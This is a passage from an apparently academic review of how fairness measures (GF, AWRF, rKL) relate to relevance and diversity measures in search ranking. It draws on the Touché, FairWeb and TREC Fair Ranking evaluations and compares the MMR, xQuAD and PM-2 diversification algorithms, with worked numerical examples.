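Across the 12 rows in the published results for Google, bias and alpha-NDCG have a Pearson correlation of −0.97, close to the reported value. Methods without quotas have a bias of at least 0.25 and an alpha-NDCG of at most 0.85, while those with quotas have a bias below 0.08 and an alpha-NDCG above 0.91. Most of the correlation comes from the gap between these two groups. Among the seven methods with equal quotas, the correlation is only −0.28.

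The correlations of −0.95 and 0.60 thus differ partly because the two calculations included different methods. With seven points, a Pearson correlation must exceed about 0.75 to be significant at the 5% level, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that no relationship exists.

Kendall's tau suggests the opposite relationship. Under proportional shares, tau between bias and alpha-NDCG was 0.88 for Google and 0.68 for the New York Times, both significant, so methods further from the proportional target tended to produce more diverse lists. None of these figures shows how often a fairer list is also more diverse for a particular query, because they are averages across queries.

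### Equal and proportional targets

Despite the studies' weaknesses, in each of them changing the target changed the fairness scores but not alpha-NDCG. At epsilon = 1, Gao and Shah's algorithm chooses clusters in the same way under either target, and alpha-NDCG for Google was 0.931 in both cases, while bias was 0.076 under equal shares and 0.153 under proportional shares. The 32 argument lists showed the same pattern.

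This effect follows from the formulas, so it is more reliable than the exact correlations, which depend on the lists researchers include. For instance, the 32-order experiment weights every order equally, although a real system may produce some orders much more often than others.

Neither study tested groups that differ from the subtopics. If the five arguments also had male and female authors, and a researcher scored every combination of stance order and gender order, tau between alpha-NDCG for stance and rKL for gender would be exactly zero, even if the target were equal shares of women and men.

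## Comparisons across real retrieval systems

How similarly fairness and relevance measures order real search systems depends largely on the fairness measure. Measures that ignore relevance, such as rKL and AWRF, order systems quite differently from relevance measures, with a Kendall's tau of about 0.3. GF gives weight only to ranks that hold a relevant document, and its tau with relevance measures ranges from 0.44 to 0.84.

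### Argument search

In the Touché shared task, research teams run their systems on the same queries to find arguments on controversial questions. In 2020 the teams submitted 21 runs covering 49 questions. The organizers asked for relevant and well-made arguments and set no goal for fairness or diversity.

Pathiyan Cherumanal and colleagues scored the first five results of each run with the measures they had used on the 32 constructed lists. The groups were again the arguments for and against, and the target was each side's share of the relevant arguments on that question. Tau was −0.27 between rKL and NDCG and −0.33 between rKL and alpha-NDCG. A lower rKL is fairer, so more relevant and more diverse runs tended to be fairer, but only weakly. The run with the higher NDCG was also fairer in about 133 of the 210 pairs of runs, compared with 105 expected by chance.

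Only the correlation with alpha-NDCG was statistically significant, but the two correlations differ by just seven pairs of runs. With 21 runs, tau must be above about 0.31 or below about -0.31 to be significant at the 5% level.

The fairness measures agreed with each other hardly any better. Tau was 0.35 between rKL and rND, and −0.11 between rND and rRD, a measure that uses the ratio of one group to the other. Part of the disagreement may come from a calculation error, since the study's rND results for constructed lists don't match the formula.

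Sakai and colleagues scored the top ten results of the same 21 runs with GF and found much closer agreement. They compared GF with ERR, D#-nDCG, and iRBU, a relevance measure that uses ERR's model of the reader but reduces the value of a result by only 1% per rank. They repeated the comparison on 18 runs from the INTENT web search task at NTCIR, the Japanese counterpart of TREC. The table gives tau between GF and each measure, with 95% confidence intervals.

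| | ERR | iRBU | D#-nDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touché, 21 runs | 0.44 (0.15 to 0.66) | 0.67 (0.46 to 0.81) | 0.65 (0.43 to 0.80) |
| INTENT, 18 runs | 0.84 (0.71 to 0.92) | 0.79 (0.62 to 0.89) | 0.90 (0.80 to 0.95) |

The same method gives intervals of −0.04 to 0.53 for the correlation between rKL fairness and NDCG, and 0.03 to 0.58 for the correlation between rKL fairness and alpha-NDCG. Both are wide enough to overlap the Touché intervals for GF.

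### Why GF follows relevance

GF and iRBU weight each rank in the same way:

iRBU = sum, over the ranks, of (chance that the reader stops there) × 0.99^rank

GF replaces the 0.99^rank in iRBU with the similarity between the groups' shares and the target. A reader stops only at a relevant document, so an irrelevant one adds nothing to either sum. The stopping chances add up to the probability that the reader finds something satisfactory. This probability is the highest GF a list can reach, and it is nearly what iRBU measures. A system that finds more relevant documents therefore has a higher limit on its fairness score, whatever groups the documents come from.

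List 1 of the eight-document example, with four relevant documents from group A, has a GF of 0.646. A list in the order A, B, B, A, in which only the last document is relevant, has a lower GF of 0.5. Exposure divergence, on which lower values are fairer, ranks the second list ahead, at 0.010 bits compared with 1 bit for List 1.

The link also appears within a single run. For the weakest Touché run, tau between iRBU and GF across the 49 questions was 0.87. The run did well on both measures for some questions and badly on both for others.

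This probably explains much of the gap between the two Touché studies, but Sakai and colleagues also used an equal target, ten results instead of five, and different relevance measures. Nobody has tested these other differences one at a time.

Fairness still changed the order of the Touché runs under GF. The run WeissSchnee-1 came first on ERR and D#-nDCG and second on iRBU, but eighth on GF. However, 14 of the 21 runs were statistically tied for first place on GF, so the drop to eighth is weak evidence of a real difference.

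In the INTENT test, the groups were the possible meanings of a query. For example, "Mikuniya" can be a tea shop, a restaurant or a hot springs resort, and assessors gave the tea shop a probability of 37%. Sakai and colleagues used these probabilities as the fairness target, so the tea shop should get 37% of the exposure. D#-nDCG also weights the meanings by these probabilities. Sakai and colleagues suggest that this shared target may be one cause of the high correlation, and that different targets could give substantially different results.

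The group labels were also derived from relevance. If a document's relevance gains for three meanings were 3, 1 and 0, Sakai and colleagues counted it as three quarters in the first group and one quarter in the second. They then calculated the fairness and diversity scores from the same labels and the same target. They propose that fair ranking and diversification may be two aspects of the same problem in some searches. The INTENT result supports this when the groups are the subtopics, but it doesn't extend to demographic groups that cut across the subtopics.

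### FairWeb

In *Overview of the NTCIR-17 FairWeb-1 Task*, Tao, Chen and colleagues applied GF to web search, using some demographic groups. The 45 topics were split equally among researchers, films and YouTube content. They grouped researchers by the pronouns in their official biographies (he, she or other) and by four bands of h-index, a measure of how often other researchers cite someone's work. They grouped films by region of origin and by number of ratings on the film site IMDb.

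Six teams, including the organizers, submitted 28 runs. On the researcher topics, three runs scored zero on every measure. Among the other 25, tau between iRBU and GF for pronouns is 0.82, with an interval of 0.70 to 0.89. Including the three failed runs would raise tau to 0.85, since a run that finds nothing relevant gets zero for both relevance and fairness. On the film topics, tau between iRBU and GF for region of origin is 0.74 among the 26 runs that scored above zero.

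The topic "cartoon movies" shows how this happens. The run THUIR-QD-RG-2 returned 12 relevant pages in its top 20, and a baseline returned two. All of these pages had the lower relevance grade, so each had a 1/4 probability of satisfying a reader. The probability that at least one page satisfies the reader is therefore 1 − 0.75¹² = 0.97 for the first run and 1 − 0.75² = 0.44 for the baseline. These values are also the upper limits on GF. The first run scored about twice as high as the baseline on relevance and on both kinds of fairness.

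A second distortion arises because Tao and colleagues count a page with no relevant film as divided equally among all the groups. Such pages add nothing to GF themselves, but they can raise the credit that later pages earn. In the better run, the first six results for "cartoon movies" were irrelevant. The seventh was relevant but covered only films in the two lowest bands of ratings. Because of the six irrelevant pages above it, the list's similarity to the equal target at that rank was still 0.95 out of 1.

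*Overview of the NTCIR-18 FairWeb-2 Task* (Tao, Sakai and colleagues) describes the follow-up task, which had 54 topics and added a small test of conversational search. Its participants noticed the same pattern. *AMS42 at the NTCIR-18 FairWeb-2 Task* (Rus, Kareem and colleagues) reports that higher performance generally led to higher fairness, though the team's two runs designed for fairness did improve on its relevance-only runs. *THUIR at the NTCIR-18 FairWeb-2 Task* reports that standard re-rankers gave promising results on all the relevance and fairness measures.

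*RSLFW at FairWeb-2 (NTCIR-18)*, which describes the winning runs, reports that relevance and GFR rose together on film topics and questions whether GFR is a suitable fairness measure. This doubt is reasonable because, for film topics in FairWeb-1, relevance had a third of the weight in GFR, and the rest went to GF, which also depends on relevance.

### The TREC Fair Ranking tracks

AWRF uses relevance judgments only to set the target, so the TREC tracks give a cleaner comparison. The 2021 track measured fairness by the continent an article was about and, for biographies, the subject's gender (Ekstrand, McDonald and colleagues, 2023, *Overview of the TREC 2021 Fair Ranking Track*). The 2022 track combined nine attributes. In both years, the main task was to produce one ranking per query for the coordinator of a Wikipedia editing project.

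| | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 13 | 27 |
| Range of NDCG | 0.004 to 0.217 | 0.518 to 0.724 |
| Range of AWRF | 0.616 to 0.830 | 0.442 to 0.525 |
| Tau between NDCG and AWRF | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| 95% interval for tau | −0.15 to 0.61 | 0.08 to 0.55 |

Tau is close to the Touché result for rKL in both years. The AWRF ranges are not comparable, because a list is much less likely to match a target spread over millions of attribute combinations than one for continents and genders.

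The best run on M1 was a different kind of system each year. In 2021, it ranked fifth on NDCG, with 0.207 against the leader's 0.217, but had the highest AWRF, with 0.830 against the NDCG leader's 0.663. The 2022 winner, tmt5, had the highest NDCG by a wide margin but ranked eighth on AWRF. Two runs with identical scores had the highest AWRF that year, and one of them, UoGRelvOnlyT1, was apparently a relevance-only system.

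Which of these 2022 runs is fairer also depends on the attribute. Ekstrand and colleagues report M1 for each attribute, and dividing it by NDCG gives an approximate AWRF. For gender, tmt5 scores 0.94 and UoGRelvOnlyT1 scores 0.87, while for article popularity, tmt5 scores 0.87 and UoGRelvOnlyT1 scores 0.96. UoGRelvOnlyT1 is ahead on all attributes combined, but someone concerned only with gender would choose tmt5.

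Das and Lease found similarly weak agreement on their TREC news data, where the groups were news sources. They ordered the systems by R-precision, the share of relevant documents in the top R results, where R is the total number of relevant documents. The rank correlation between this order and the order by fairness was quite low.

### Six re-rankers on the 2022 data

The most recent test of demographic fairness, *Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?* (Samuel, Van Durme and Yang, 2026), uses the TREC 2022 collection to compare six language models that re-rank search results. Three of them, ReasonRank, Qwen3-Reranker and Rank1, are reasoning models, which the paper defines as models that generate intermediate steps before judging relevance. The other three, RankZephyr, RankLLaMA and MonoT5, score or order documents directly.

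Each model re-ranked the top 500 articles from a first pass. One first pass used BM25 with TREC's original keywords, and another used it with natural-language queries that GPT-4o-mini wrote from those keywords. For example, "Sailing, ocean, sailboat, paddle" became "basic overview of sailing and types of sailboats". Samuel and colleagues also tried a first pass that compared numerical representations of meaning, and one that combined this method with BM25. None of the prompts mentioned fairness.

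A further test used the relevance labels to build a first pass of 500 articles with an NDCG of 0.9. This gave a model enough relevant articles to fill the top ten and still have a choice of groups. The test therefore separates a failure to find relevant articles from a failure to balance them across groups. The table gives NDCG and AWRF for the top ten results.

| | NDCG, keywords | AWRF | NDCG, rewritten queries | AWRF | NDCG, near-perfect first pass | AWRF |
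|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pass | 0.247 | 0.338 | 0.540 | 0.336 | 0.886 | 0.352 |
| RankZephyr | 0.567 | 0.333 | 0.760 | 0.338 | 0.972 | 0.353 |
| ReasonRank | 0.455 | 0.337 | 0.712 | 0.338 | 1.000 | 0.350 |
| RankLLaMA | 0.271 | 0.333 | 0.526 | 0.337 | 0.825 | 0.345 |
| MonoT5 | 0.391 | 0.338 | 0.721 | 0.343 | 1.000 | 0.345 |
| Qwen3-Reranker | 0.373 | 0.338 | 0.617 | 0.337 | 0.923 | 0.350 |
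| Rank1 | 0.503 | 0.333 | 0.721 | 0.344 | 0.996 | 0.348 |

NDCG ranged from 0.247 to 1.000, while AWRF stayed between 0.33 and 0.35 throughout, including in the two settings the table leaves out. Reasoning had no consistent effect on AWRF. In the near-perfect test, among the models that score one article at a time, the two reasoning models had slightly higher AWRF than the two non-reasoning models. Of the two models that compare articles in a list, the reasoning model had slightly lower AWRF.

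Samuel and colleagues offer three explanations. The models were trained only on relevance judgments, so their training didn't take groups into account. Articles often omit demographic facts, particularly geography. And a re-ranker can't add groups that are missing from the first-pass results.

A fourth explanation is that AWRF had little room to change. The target covers more than 11 million combinations of attributes, and a list of ten articles can match only a few. If the combinations in a list account for 17% of the target, the list's AWRF can't exceed 0.35, however well it divides exposure among them. The TREC runs, with 500 articles per list, scored between 0.44 and 0.52.

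This also weakens the study's statistical test, which found every re-ranker equivalent to its first pass on AWRF. The test counted differences of less than 0.05 as equivalent, but all the values in the table lie within 0.02 of each other. Re-ranking didn't change this score, but it may still have changed the balance of women and men.

### The scores for geography

Scores for single attributes vary more. Samuel and colleagues report these scores as M1, but ReasonRank and MonoT5 had an NDCG of 1.000 in the near-perfect test, so their M1 is practically the same as their AWRF.

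| Attribute | ReasonRank | MonoT5 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of languages with the same article | 0.941 | 0.959 |
| First letter of the title | 0.937 | 0.952 |
| Gender | 0.926 | 0.901 |
| Location of the article's sources | 0.864 | 0.890 |
| Location of the article's subject | 0.820 | 0.827 |

Every model scored lowest on the location of the subject. Samuel and colleagues attribute this mainly to missing information in the text. They also conclude that some groups are underrepresented even among highly relevant articles.

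The target is another likely cause. Half of the geography target comes from world population, and Asia has 60% of the world's people, so the target requires articles on Asian subjects to get at least 30% of the exposure for every query, even one about sailing boats. A representative sample of the relevant articles in the English Wikipedia would often fall short of that. Geography also has more groups than most of the other attributes, which makes its target harder to match with ten results.

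The averages over all queries show no broadening effect from reasoning, but a single example can suggest one. For the sailing query, seven of BM25's first ten articles were about American subjects and two about Canadian ones. After Rank1 re-ranked the results, the list included subjects from Indonesia, Palau and Portugal.

Samuel and colleagues also conclude that query wording influences both relevance and fairness, but their figures support only the effect on relevance. Rewriting the queries more than doubled BM25's NDCG, from 0.247 to 0.540, while its AWRF barely changed, from 0.338 to 0.336.

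### When a combined score follows one of its parts

Because AWRF hardly varied, M1 was nearly a copy of NDCG. In the near-perfect test, MonoT5 and RankLLaMA both had an AWRF of 0.345:

MonoT5: 0.345 × 1.000 = 0.345

RankLLaMA: 0.345 × 0.825 = 0.285

The published M1 for RankLLaMA is 0.287, presumably because TREC multiplies the two scores for each query before averaging. MonoT5 leads by 21%, entirely because of relevance. The highest AWRF in the table is only 6% above the lowest, so choosing a system by M1 here would mean choosing almost entirely by relevance.

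In the second task of the TREC tracks, fairness dominated the combined score in 2022 but not in 2021. Each system supplied 100 rankings per query, and in both years the organizers scored them by expected exposure loss. This is the squared distance between the groups' exposure and the target, which equals disparity minus twice the alignment with the target, plus a constant. In 2022, disparity ranged from 1.1 to 4.2 and alignment only from 0.02 to 0.11, so ranking the 11 runs by loss gave the same order as ranking them by disparity. In 2021, alignment ranged from 2.2 to 11.8 and disparity from 1.4 to 9.5. Since alignment counts double, the order by loss mostly followed alignment, with a tau of 0.85.

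### Limits of correlations across systems

Confidence intervals for tau assume that the runs are independent, but teams usually submit several variants of one system. The 27 runs in the TREC 2022 track came from five teams. Eight runs, all from one team and with names starting with "rmit", had both low NDCG and low AWRF. Without those eight, tau between NDCG and AWRF falls from 0.34 to 0.11, and among the eight it is −0.32. The overall tau therefore reflects one team's position relative to the others more than a general relationship between relevance and fairness.

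A few failed runs can have the same effect. In 2021, two runs had an NDCG of 0.0035 and the two lowest AWRF scores. Leaving them out reduces tau from 0.27 to −0.02.

Tau is unstable when scores fall in a narrow range because it ignores the size of differences. In the re-ranker study, tau between NDCG and AWRF for the seven systems in the table is −0.43 with keyword queries and 0.57 with rewritten ones. But AWRF differs by at most 0.008 across the systems within either setting, so both values depend on differences too small to matter, and neither shows that relevance and fairness conflict or go together.

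Significance tests on the scores themselves can reveal this problem. On the FairWeb-1 researcher topics, the only significant differences in fairness were between runs that worked and runs that scored zero. The tau of 0.82 is nevertheless high, partly because relevance and GF use the same judgments. If a run happens to find more relevant pages on one of the 15 topics, both scores rise.

Averages over queries can also hide a conflict that exists within most queries. Suppose two systems have these invented scores:

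| Query | Relevance of P | Relevance of Q | Fairness of P | Fairness of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.73 |

P is better on both averages, so tau would count this pair as agreement. But on two of the three queries, the more relevant system is less fair. An average also doesn't show which group is left out. With two groups and an equal target, a system that leaves out women on every query has the same average AWRF, 0.689, as one that leaves out women on half of the queries and men on the other half.

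The results also vary with the type of data. *Evaluation Measures of Individual Item Fairness for Recommender Systems* (2023) compared relevance measures with measures of fairness to individual items. Tau was between 0.33 and 0.62 on music data and between 0.14 and 0.52 on film data. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* reports correlations from −0.64 to 0.77 between relevance measures and two measures that combine fairness and relevance.

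Many of these systems had no fairness goal, or could not fully pursue one. The Touché teams optimized for relevance and quality. *Overview of the TREC 2019 Fair Ranking Track* (Biega, Diaz and colleagues, 2020) reports that teams didn't know the author groups when they submitted their runs. In the 2021 track, the organizers didn't disclose gender. A weak correlation between relevance and fairness among such systems shows that the most relevant system isn't reliably the fairest. It can't show how much relevance a system would lose by aiming for fairness, because that depends on rankings that possibly no team submitted. Measuring the loss requires changing one system's rankings and comparing its scores before and after.

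## Experiments that use diversification to make rankings fairer

Diversification algorithms can make a ranking fairer if they treat groups as subtopics, but the results vary. On Wikipedia articles in 2021, one method raised AWRF from 0.65 to 0.82 while NDCG fell by about 0.01. A similar method brought no gain in 2022. On web pages, where developers had to guess the groups, some diversified rankings scored lower on gender fairness than the original rankings.

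### Three diversification algorithms

Each algorithm starts with a relevance ranking and builds a new list from the top, one document at a time. The algorithms differ in how they score the remaining candidates.

Maximal marginal relevance (MMR) subtracts a penalty if a candidate resembles a document already in the list:

MMR score = λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × greatest similarity to any document already chosen

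The designer sets λ between 0 and 1. MMR needs no list of subtopics, so researchers call it an implicit method.

xQuAD (explicit query aspect diversification) requires a list of subtopics and a weight for each:

xQuAD score = (1 − λ) × relevance + λ × sum, over the subtopics, of (weight × coverage × chance that no chosen document covers the subtopic)

Coverage is the estimated probability that a document covers a subtopic. The last factor shrinks each time the list covers a subtopic, much as alpha-NDCG gives less credit for repeating a subtopic.

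PM-2 uses the Sainte-Laguë method, which New Zealand uses to allot seats in parliament. Subtopics are the parties, their target shares are the votes, and places in the list are the seats. The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Divide each subtopic's votes by 2 × (seats it holds) + 1.
2. Find the subtopic with the largest quotient.
3. Multiply each candidate's coverage of that subtopic by its quotient and by λ. Do the same for the other subtopics with 1 − λ, add everything up, and choose the candidate with the highest total.
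4. Divide one seat among the subtopics in proportion to the chosen document's coverage of them.

Suppose groups A and B take the place of subtopics, the target is 80–20, every document belongs to one group, and λ is 0.9. PM-2 fills five places like this:

| Rank | Quotient for A | Quotient for B | Group chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 / 1 = 80 | 20 / 1 = 20 | A |
| 2 | 80 / 3 = 26.7 | 20 / 1 = 20 | A |
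| 3 | 80 / 5 = 16 | 20 / 1 = 20 | B |
| 4 | 80 / 5 = 16 | 20 / 3 = 6.7 | A |
| 5 | 80 / 7 = 11.4 | 20 / 3 = 6.7 | A |

The list has four documents from A and one from B, exactly the target mix.

### What changes when groups replace subtopics

Only PM-2 keeps to a proportional target as the list grows. In the same example, it fills the first ten places with eight documents from A and two from B. If xQuAD used weights of 0.8 and 0.2, a coverage of 0.5 for every document and no relevance term, it would choose six from A and four from B, and would approach equal shares in a longer list.

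xQuAD is even less proportional when group labels are certain. If a document's coverage of its group is 1, selecting it reduces the group's remaining value to zero, so xQuAD includes one document from each group and then ranks by relevance alone. MMR does the same if documents have a similarity of 1 within a group and 0 between groups. MMR has no target proportions, so it treats a group that should get 80% of the places the same as one that should get 20%.

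PM-2 still doesn't match an exposure target exactly, because it counts a place at rank one the same as a place at rank five. In the table, B holds 20% of the places but gets 17% of the exposure. PM-2 also doesn't search for the most relevant list at a given level of fairness, which Singh and Joachims's linear program does.

Group labels also contain less information than subtopic labels. In ordinary diversification, a document's coverage of a subtopic reflects how well it answers one version of the query, so coverage includes relevance. A group label shows only who wrote a document or who appears in it. If a designer puts group labels into PM-2's formula and adds nothing else, the algorithm will fill B's seat with any document from B, relevant or not.

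### Academic search with hidden groups

McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis (2022), in *Search Results Diversification for Effective Fair Ranking in Academic Search*, tested all three algorithms on data from TREC's 2019 and 2020 fair ranking tracks. The task was to re-rank academic papers fairly for groups of authors without knowing what the groups were. The researchers therefore diversified over three characteristics that they assumed might matter:

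- Author experience, which they estimated from the author's total citations in the collection.
- Journal exposure, the number of papers in the collection from the same journal or conference.
- Topics, which a statistical model identified from the text.

Three algorithms and seven combinations of these characteristics gave 21 methods, which they compared with a random order and with DPH, a standard formula for ranking by relevance. The evaluation used two real groupings of papers, one by whether any author had an h-index below 15 and the other by the economic development of the authors' countries.

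The main measure is the disparate treatment ratio, which divides one group's exposure per unit of relevance by the other's. A ratio of 1 is fair under Singh and Joachims's disparate treatment constraint. The table gives some of the average ratios.

| Ranking | H-index, 2019 | Development, 2019 | H-index, 2020 | Development, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance only (DPH) | 7.99 | 1.19 | 6.83 | 2.19 |
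| Random order | 8.14 | 1.39 | 7.37 | 1.97 |
| xQuAD, author experience | 5.24 | 0.61 | 4.77 | 1.10 |
| xQuAD, topics | 5.37 | 1.00 | 4.48 | 1.54 |
| PM-2, author experience | 5.51 | 0.88 | 4.95 | 1.43 |
| MMR, author experience | 5.63 | 1.61 | 4.90 | 3.76 |

McDonald and colleagues report that xQuAD increased fairness by up to 50%. This figure comes from the last column, where xQuAD with author experience halved the ratio from 2.19 to 1.10. For h-index in 2020, the ratio fell by only about a third, to 4.48.

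The paper also states that every method was fairer than both baselines, but its results contradict this. MMR with author experience was less fair than DPH on development in both years. In 2019, its ratio of 0.61 means that the second group had 1.64 times as much exposure for its relevance as the first. DPH's imbalance was smaller, with a ratio of 1.19 in favour of the first group. By that standard, 14 of the 21 methods were less fair than DPH on development in 2019, including all 12 that combined two or three characteristics.

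An average ratio is also hard to interpret because equal and opposite imbalances do not cancel out. Two queries with ratios of 4 and 1/4, for example, have an average of 2.1. Random ordering favours neither group, yet its average ratio for h-index was about 8. Much of the score may therefore come from differences in the groups' sizes or relevance, or from a few queries with extreme ratios.

A second measure uses expected clicks instead of exposure. All 21 methods improved on DPH by this measure, lowering the ratio for h-index from about 4 to about 2. For development in 2020, the click ratio was below 1 for every method while the exposure ratio was above 1, so which group was ahead depends on the measure.

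McDonald and colleagues report no relevance score such as NDCG, so the experiment doesn't establish how diversification affects relevance. In both ratios, the exposure a group deserves depends on relevance, but neither ratio measures how many relevant papers are near the top. Melucci's swaps reduced relevance only slightly on data from the same tracks, but xQuAD may rearrange a list more than a few swaps do.

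xQuAD had the best exposure ratio in all four columns. PM-2's proportional rule may have had no advantage here because it aimed at the wrong proportions. Its target was how common each characteristic was in the whole collection, while the measure rewards exposure in proportion to relevance.

The comparison with MMR is less reliable. As printed, the similarity formula gives the average difference between two papers' scores, so it is higher for papers that are less alike. Subtracting it would favour papers like those already chosen, the opposite of what the text describes. The MMR results are informative only if the experiment used a different formula.

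The significance tests may also make the differences look more certain than they are. The tests used all 100 repetitions of each query, but the algorithms always give the same ranking for the same query, so the repetitions add no new evidence.

### Wikipedia articles, with and without gains

The 2021 TREC track gives a clearer picture because it measured relevance too. Jaenich, McDonald and Ounis (2021), in *University of Glasgow Terrier Team at the TREC 2021 Fair Ranking*, used a proportional method like PM-2 to balance regions and genders in lists of Wikipedia articles. They guessed gender from the names in article titles, made a separate ranking for each attribute, and merged the rankings. They kept the retrieval formula the same and varied the target:

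| Target for the groups | NDCG | AWRF |
|---|---|---|
| None (relevance only) | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| World population for regions, share of the collection for gender | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| Each group's share of predicted relevance | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Both of these combined | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| Both, with learned weights | 0.17 | 0.81 |

The combined target gave the highest AWRF and was also the closest to the average that TREC used as its target. The run with this target had the best combined score of any entry on 24 of the 49 queries. Diversification improved fairness substantially with almost no loss of relevance, but the gain depended on choosing nearly the same target as the evaluators.

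For repeated searches, however, the same team found that diversified rankings had a worse expected exposure loss, for which lower is better: between 27.1 and 28.8, compared with 15.1 for the relevance-only ranking. Jaenich and colleagues found this surprising and offered no explanation.

In the 2022 track, diversification did not help, even with single rankings. In *University of Glasgow Terrier Team at the TREC 2022 Fair Ranking*, Jaenich, McDonald and Ounis (2022) accounted for the attention each rank receives, to correct for PM-2 treating all positions alike. With specific exposure targets, their method scored 0.598 on NDCG and 0.524 on AWRF, compared with 0.604 and 0.525 for the relevance-only run. When the target was equal exposure, the scores fell to 0.518 and 0.512.

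This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of diversification, because the team mistakenly submitted a relevance-only baseline that used a stronger version of the retrieval model than the diversified runs did. The many attribute combinations in the 2022 target also left less room to improve AWRF than in 2021. The loss with equal exposure is easier to explain, because TREC used a different target.

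In 2022, Jaenich and colleagues prepared a pool of rankings for repeated searches, with each ranking fair on one attribute, and trained a program to choose which to show next. The best version cut expected exposure loss from 2.22 to 1.12, mainly by spreading exposure more widely. But the part of the measure that rewards exposure for the right groups fell from 0.079 to 0.048.

A team at RMIT University tried diversification without group labels in 2021, using other features of the articles, according to NIST's *Proceedings* (2021). In NIST's *Fair Ranking Track results*, the team's original ranking scored 0.1317 and one of the re-ranked versions scored only 0.0026. A high score requires both relevance and fairness, and AWRF can't fall that far with so few groups, so nearly all the loss must have been in relevance. A fault in the re-ranking is a more likely cause than diversification itself.

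RMIT also submitted the eight runs that scored low on both NDCG and AWRF in 2022. One of them retrieved articles with BM25, applied PM-2 to every attribute and merged the results (NIST, 2022). The Glasgow team used a neural retrieval model, so the gap between the two teams may come mostly from retrieval rather than PM-2.

### Web pages with guessed groups

FairWeb-1 was harder because teams had to identify for themselves which researchers, films or YouTube creators a page was about. Tu, Li and colleagues submitted two runs designed only for relevance and three designed for fairness as well (*THUIR at the NTCIR-17 FairWeb-1 Task*). The table shows relevance (iRBU) and fairness (GF) for two kinds of topic.

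| Run | Researchers, iRBU | Researchers, GF for gender | YouTube, iRBU | YouTube, GF for subscribers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned relevance model | 0.656 | 0.583 | 0.375 | 0.342 |
| Merged word-matching results | 0.601 | 0.582 | 0.403 | 0.383 |
| Groups added to the query text | 0.580 | 0.499 | 0.392 | 0.360 |
| PM-2 | 0.596 | 0.509 | 0.440 | 0.411 |
| xQuAD | 0.535 | 0.535 | 0.365 | 0.355 |

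The two relevance-only runs had the highest GF for gender. PM-2 had the highest GF on YouTube topics, but it also had the highest relevance there, which tends to raise GF. Dividing GF by iRBU removes most of this effect. PM-2's ratio on YouTube topics is 0.93, below the merged word-matching run's 0.95, so its higher GF was probably due to better relevance. For gender, PM-2's ratio is 0.85, nearly tied with the query-text run for the lowest of the five.

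By the same calculation, xQuAD has the best balance on both kinds of topic, with ratios of 1.00 and 0.97. This may be misleading, because GF counts irrelevant pages as evenly divided among the groups, and xQuAD returned the least relevant results. xQuAD started from word-matching scores, while PM-2 used a neural re-ranker, so the two runs don't show which diversification algorithm is better.

Tu and colleagues suspect that inaccurate group estimates made the fairness-aware runs perform worse. They estimated the gender balance of a page by counting gendered words and had no h-index data. For films and YouTube creators, they searched the web for names that appeared on the page and took the first close match. If they found no names, they assumed the page matched the target exactly.

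They also suggest that relevance and fairness can improve together, because relevant pages contain many people or films, and the mix will be varied if the search is unbiased. This would help only if that mix is close to the target.

In *RMIT_IR at the NTCIR-17 FairWeb-1 Task*, Cherumanal, Ji and colleagues applied PM-2 to BM25 rankings and found no statistically significant improvement. On researcher topics, GF for gender fell from 0.469 to 0.357, or to 0.413 when PM-2 re-ranked only the top 50 pages. On YouTube topics, GF rose from 0.178 to 0.315.

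At least part of the YouTube gain must have come from PM-2 moving relevant pages up. The original ranking's iRBU on these topics was 0.17, which limits its GF to about 0.21 however well it balances the groups. PM-2 may have moved relevant pages up because of how the team estimated subscribers. They used follower counts where they could, and otherwise the number of comments or ratings on the page. Pages with such numbers may be more likely to be about a YouTube creator.

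For researchers, Cherumanal and colleagues guessed gender from first names and took the h-index from the first Google Scholar result, entering zero if there was none. They think errors in these labels may explain the poor results on researcher topics.

Even a fairly accurate classifier can cancel most of the gain in fairness from PM-2. In the earlier example, 30 of 100 results are by women, and the classifier labels 27 women and 14 men as women. With an equal target, PM-2 would give half the places to documents from this group of 41 and half to documents from the other 59, which include three by women. If it picked evenly within each group, women would hold about 35% of the places, although their share would be 50% according to the labels.

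The same team also tried a simpler method, which adds a fairness score to each page's relevance score. The fairness score compares the groups on that page with the target. A page about one woman counts as unbalanced even if every other page in the list is about a man, so the method can't correct an imbalance in the list. For unordered groups such as gender, the printed formula gives a higher score to pages further from the target. The method still scored higher than PM-2 on relevance, perhaps because its best run started from a better ranking and gave relevance half the weight instead of a tenth.

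### Several attributes at once

Both FairWeb teams handled two attributes by making a balanced ranking for each and merging the two rankings with reciprocal rank fusion. This method sums 1 / (60 + rank) for each document across the rankings and sorts the documents by their totals. The merged list doesn't necessarily keep the balance of either ranking.

Suppose we rank four researchers, a woman and a man with high h-indexes (WH and MH) and a woman and a man with low ones (WL and ML). The ranking WH, ML, WL, MH alternates between women and men, and the ranking WL, WH, ML, MH alternates between low and high h-index. Merging them gives WH, WL, ML, MH. This puts both women first and raises women's share of exposure from 58.6% in the first ranking to 63.7%.

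Pathiyan Cherumanal, Scholer and Spina (2025) compared a wider range of attributes in *Diversification and Fairness in Search*, using data from TREC 2021, TREC 2022 and FairWeb-1. Explicit diversification, the family that includes xQuAD and PM-2, improved fairness for nominal attributes, which are unordered categories such as gender or region. It also improved intersectional fairness, which concerns combinations of attributes. It failed with ordinal attributes, such as bands of h-index.

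One likely reason is that neither xQuAD nor PM-2 uses the order of the groups. If the system in Sakai and colleagues' scholarship example runs out of applicants from the second-lowest income group, PM-2 treats the third group and the richest the same because both have a target of zero, whereas an ordinal measure would favour the third. Order matters only when an algorithm misses the target, since an exact match would also score perfectly on an ordinal measure. In FairWeb-1, the ordinal attributes were also among the hardest to label, which could have caused some of the failures.

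The study also found that rankings could be fair on several attributes without being diverse. For example, List 2 of the eight-document example balances groups A and B but covers only subtopic x. Balancing the list on a second attribute, such as region, would bring in subtopic y only if the documents on y happened to come from an underrepresented region.

### Side-by-side results

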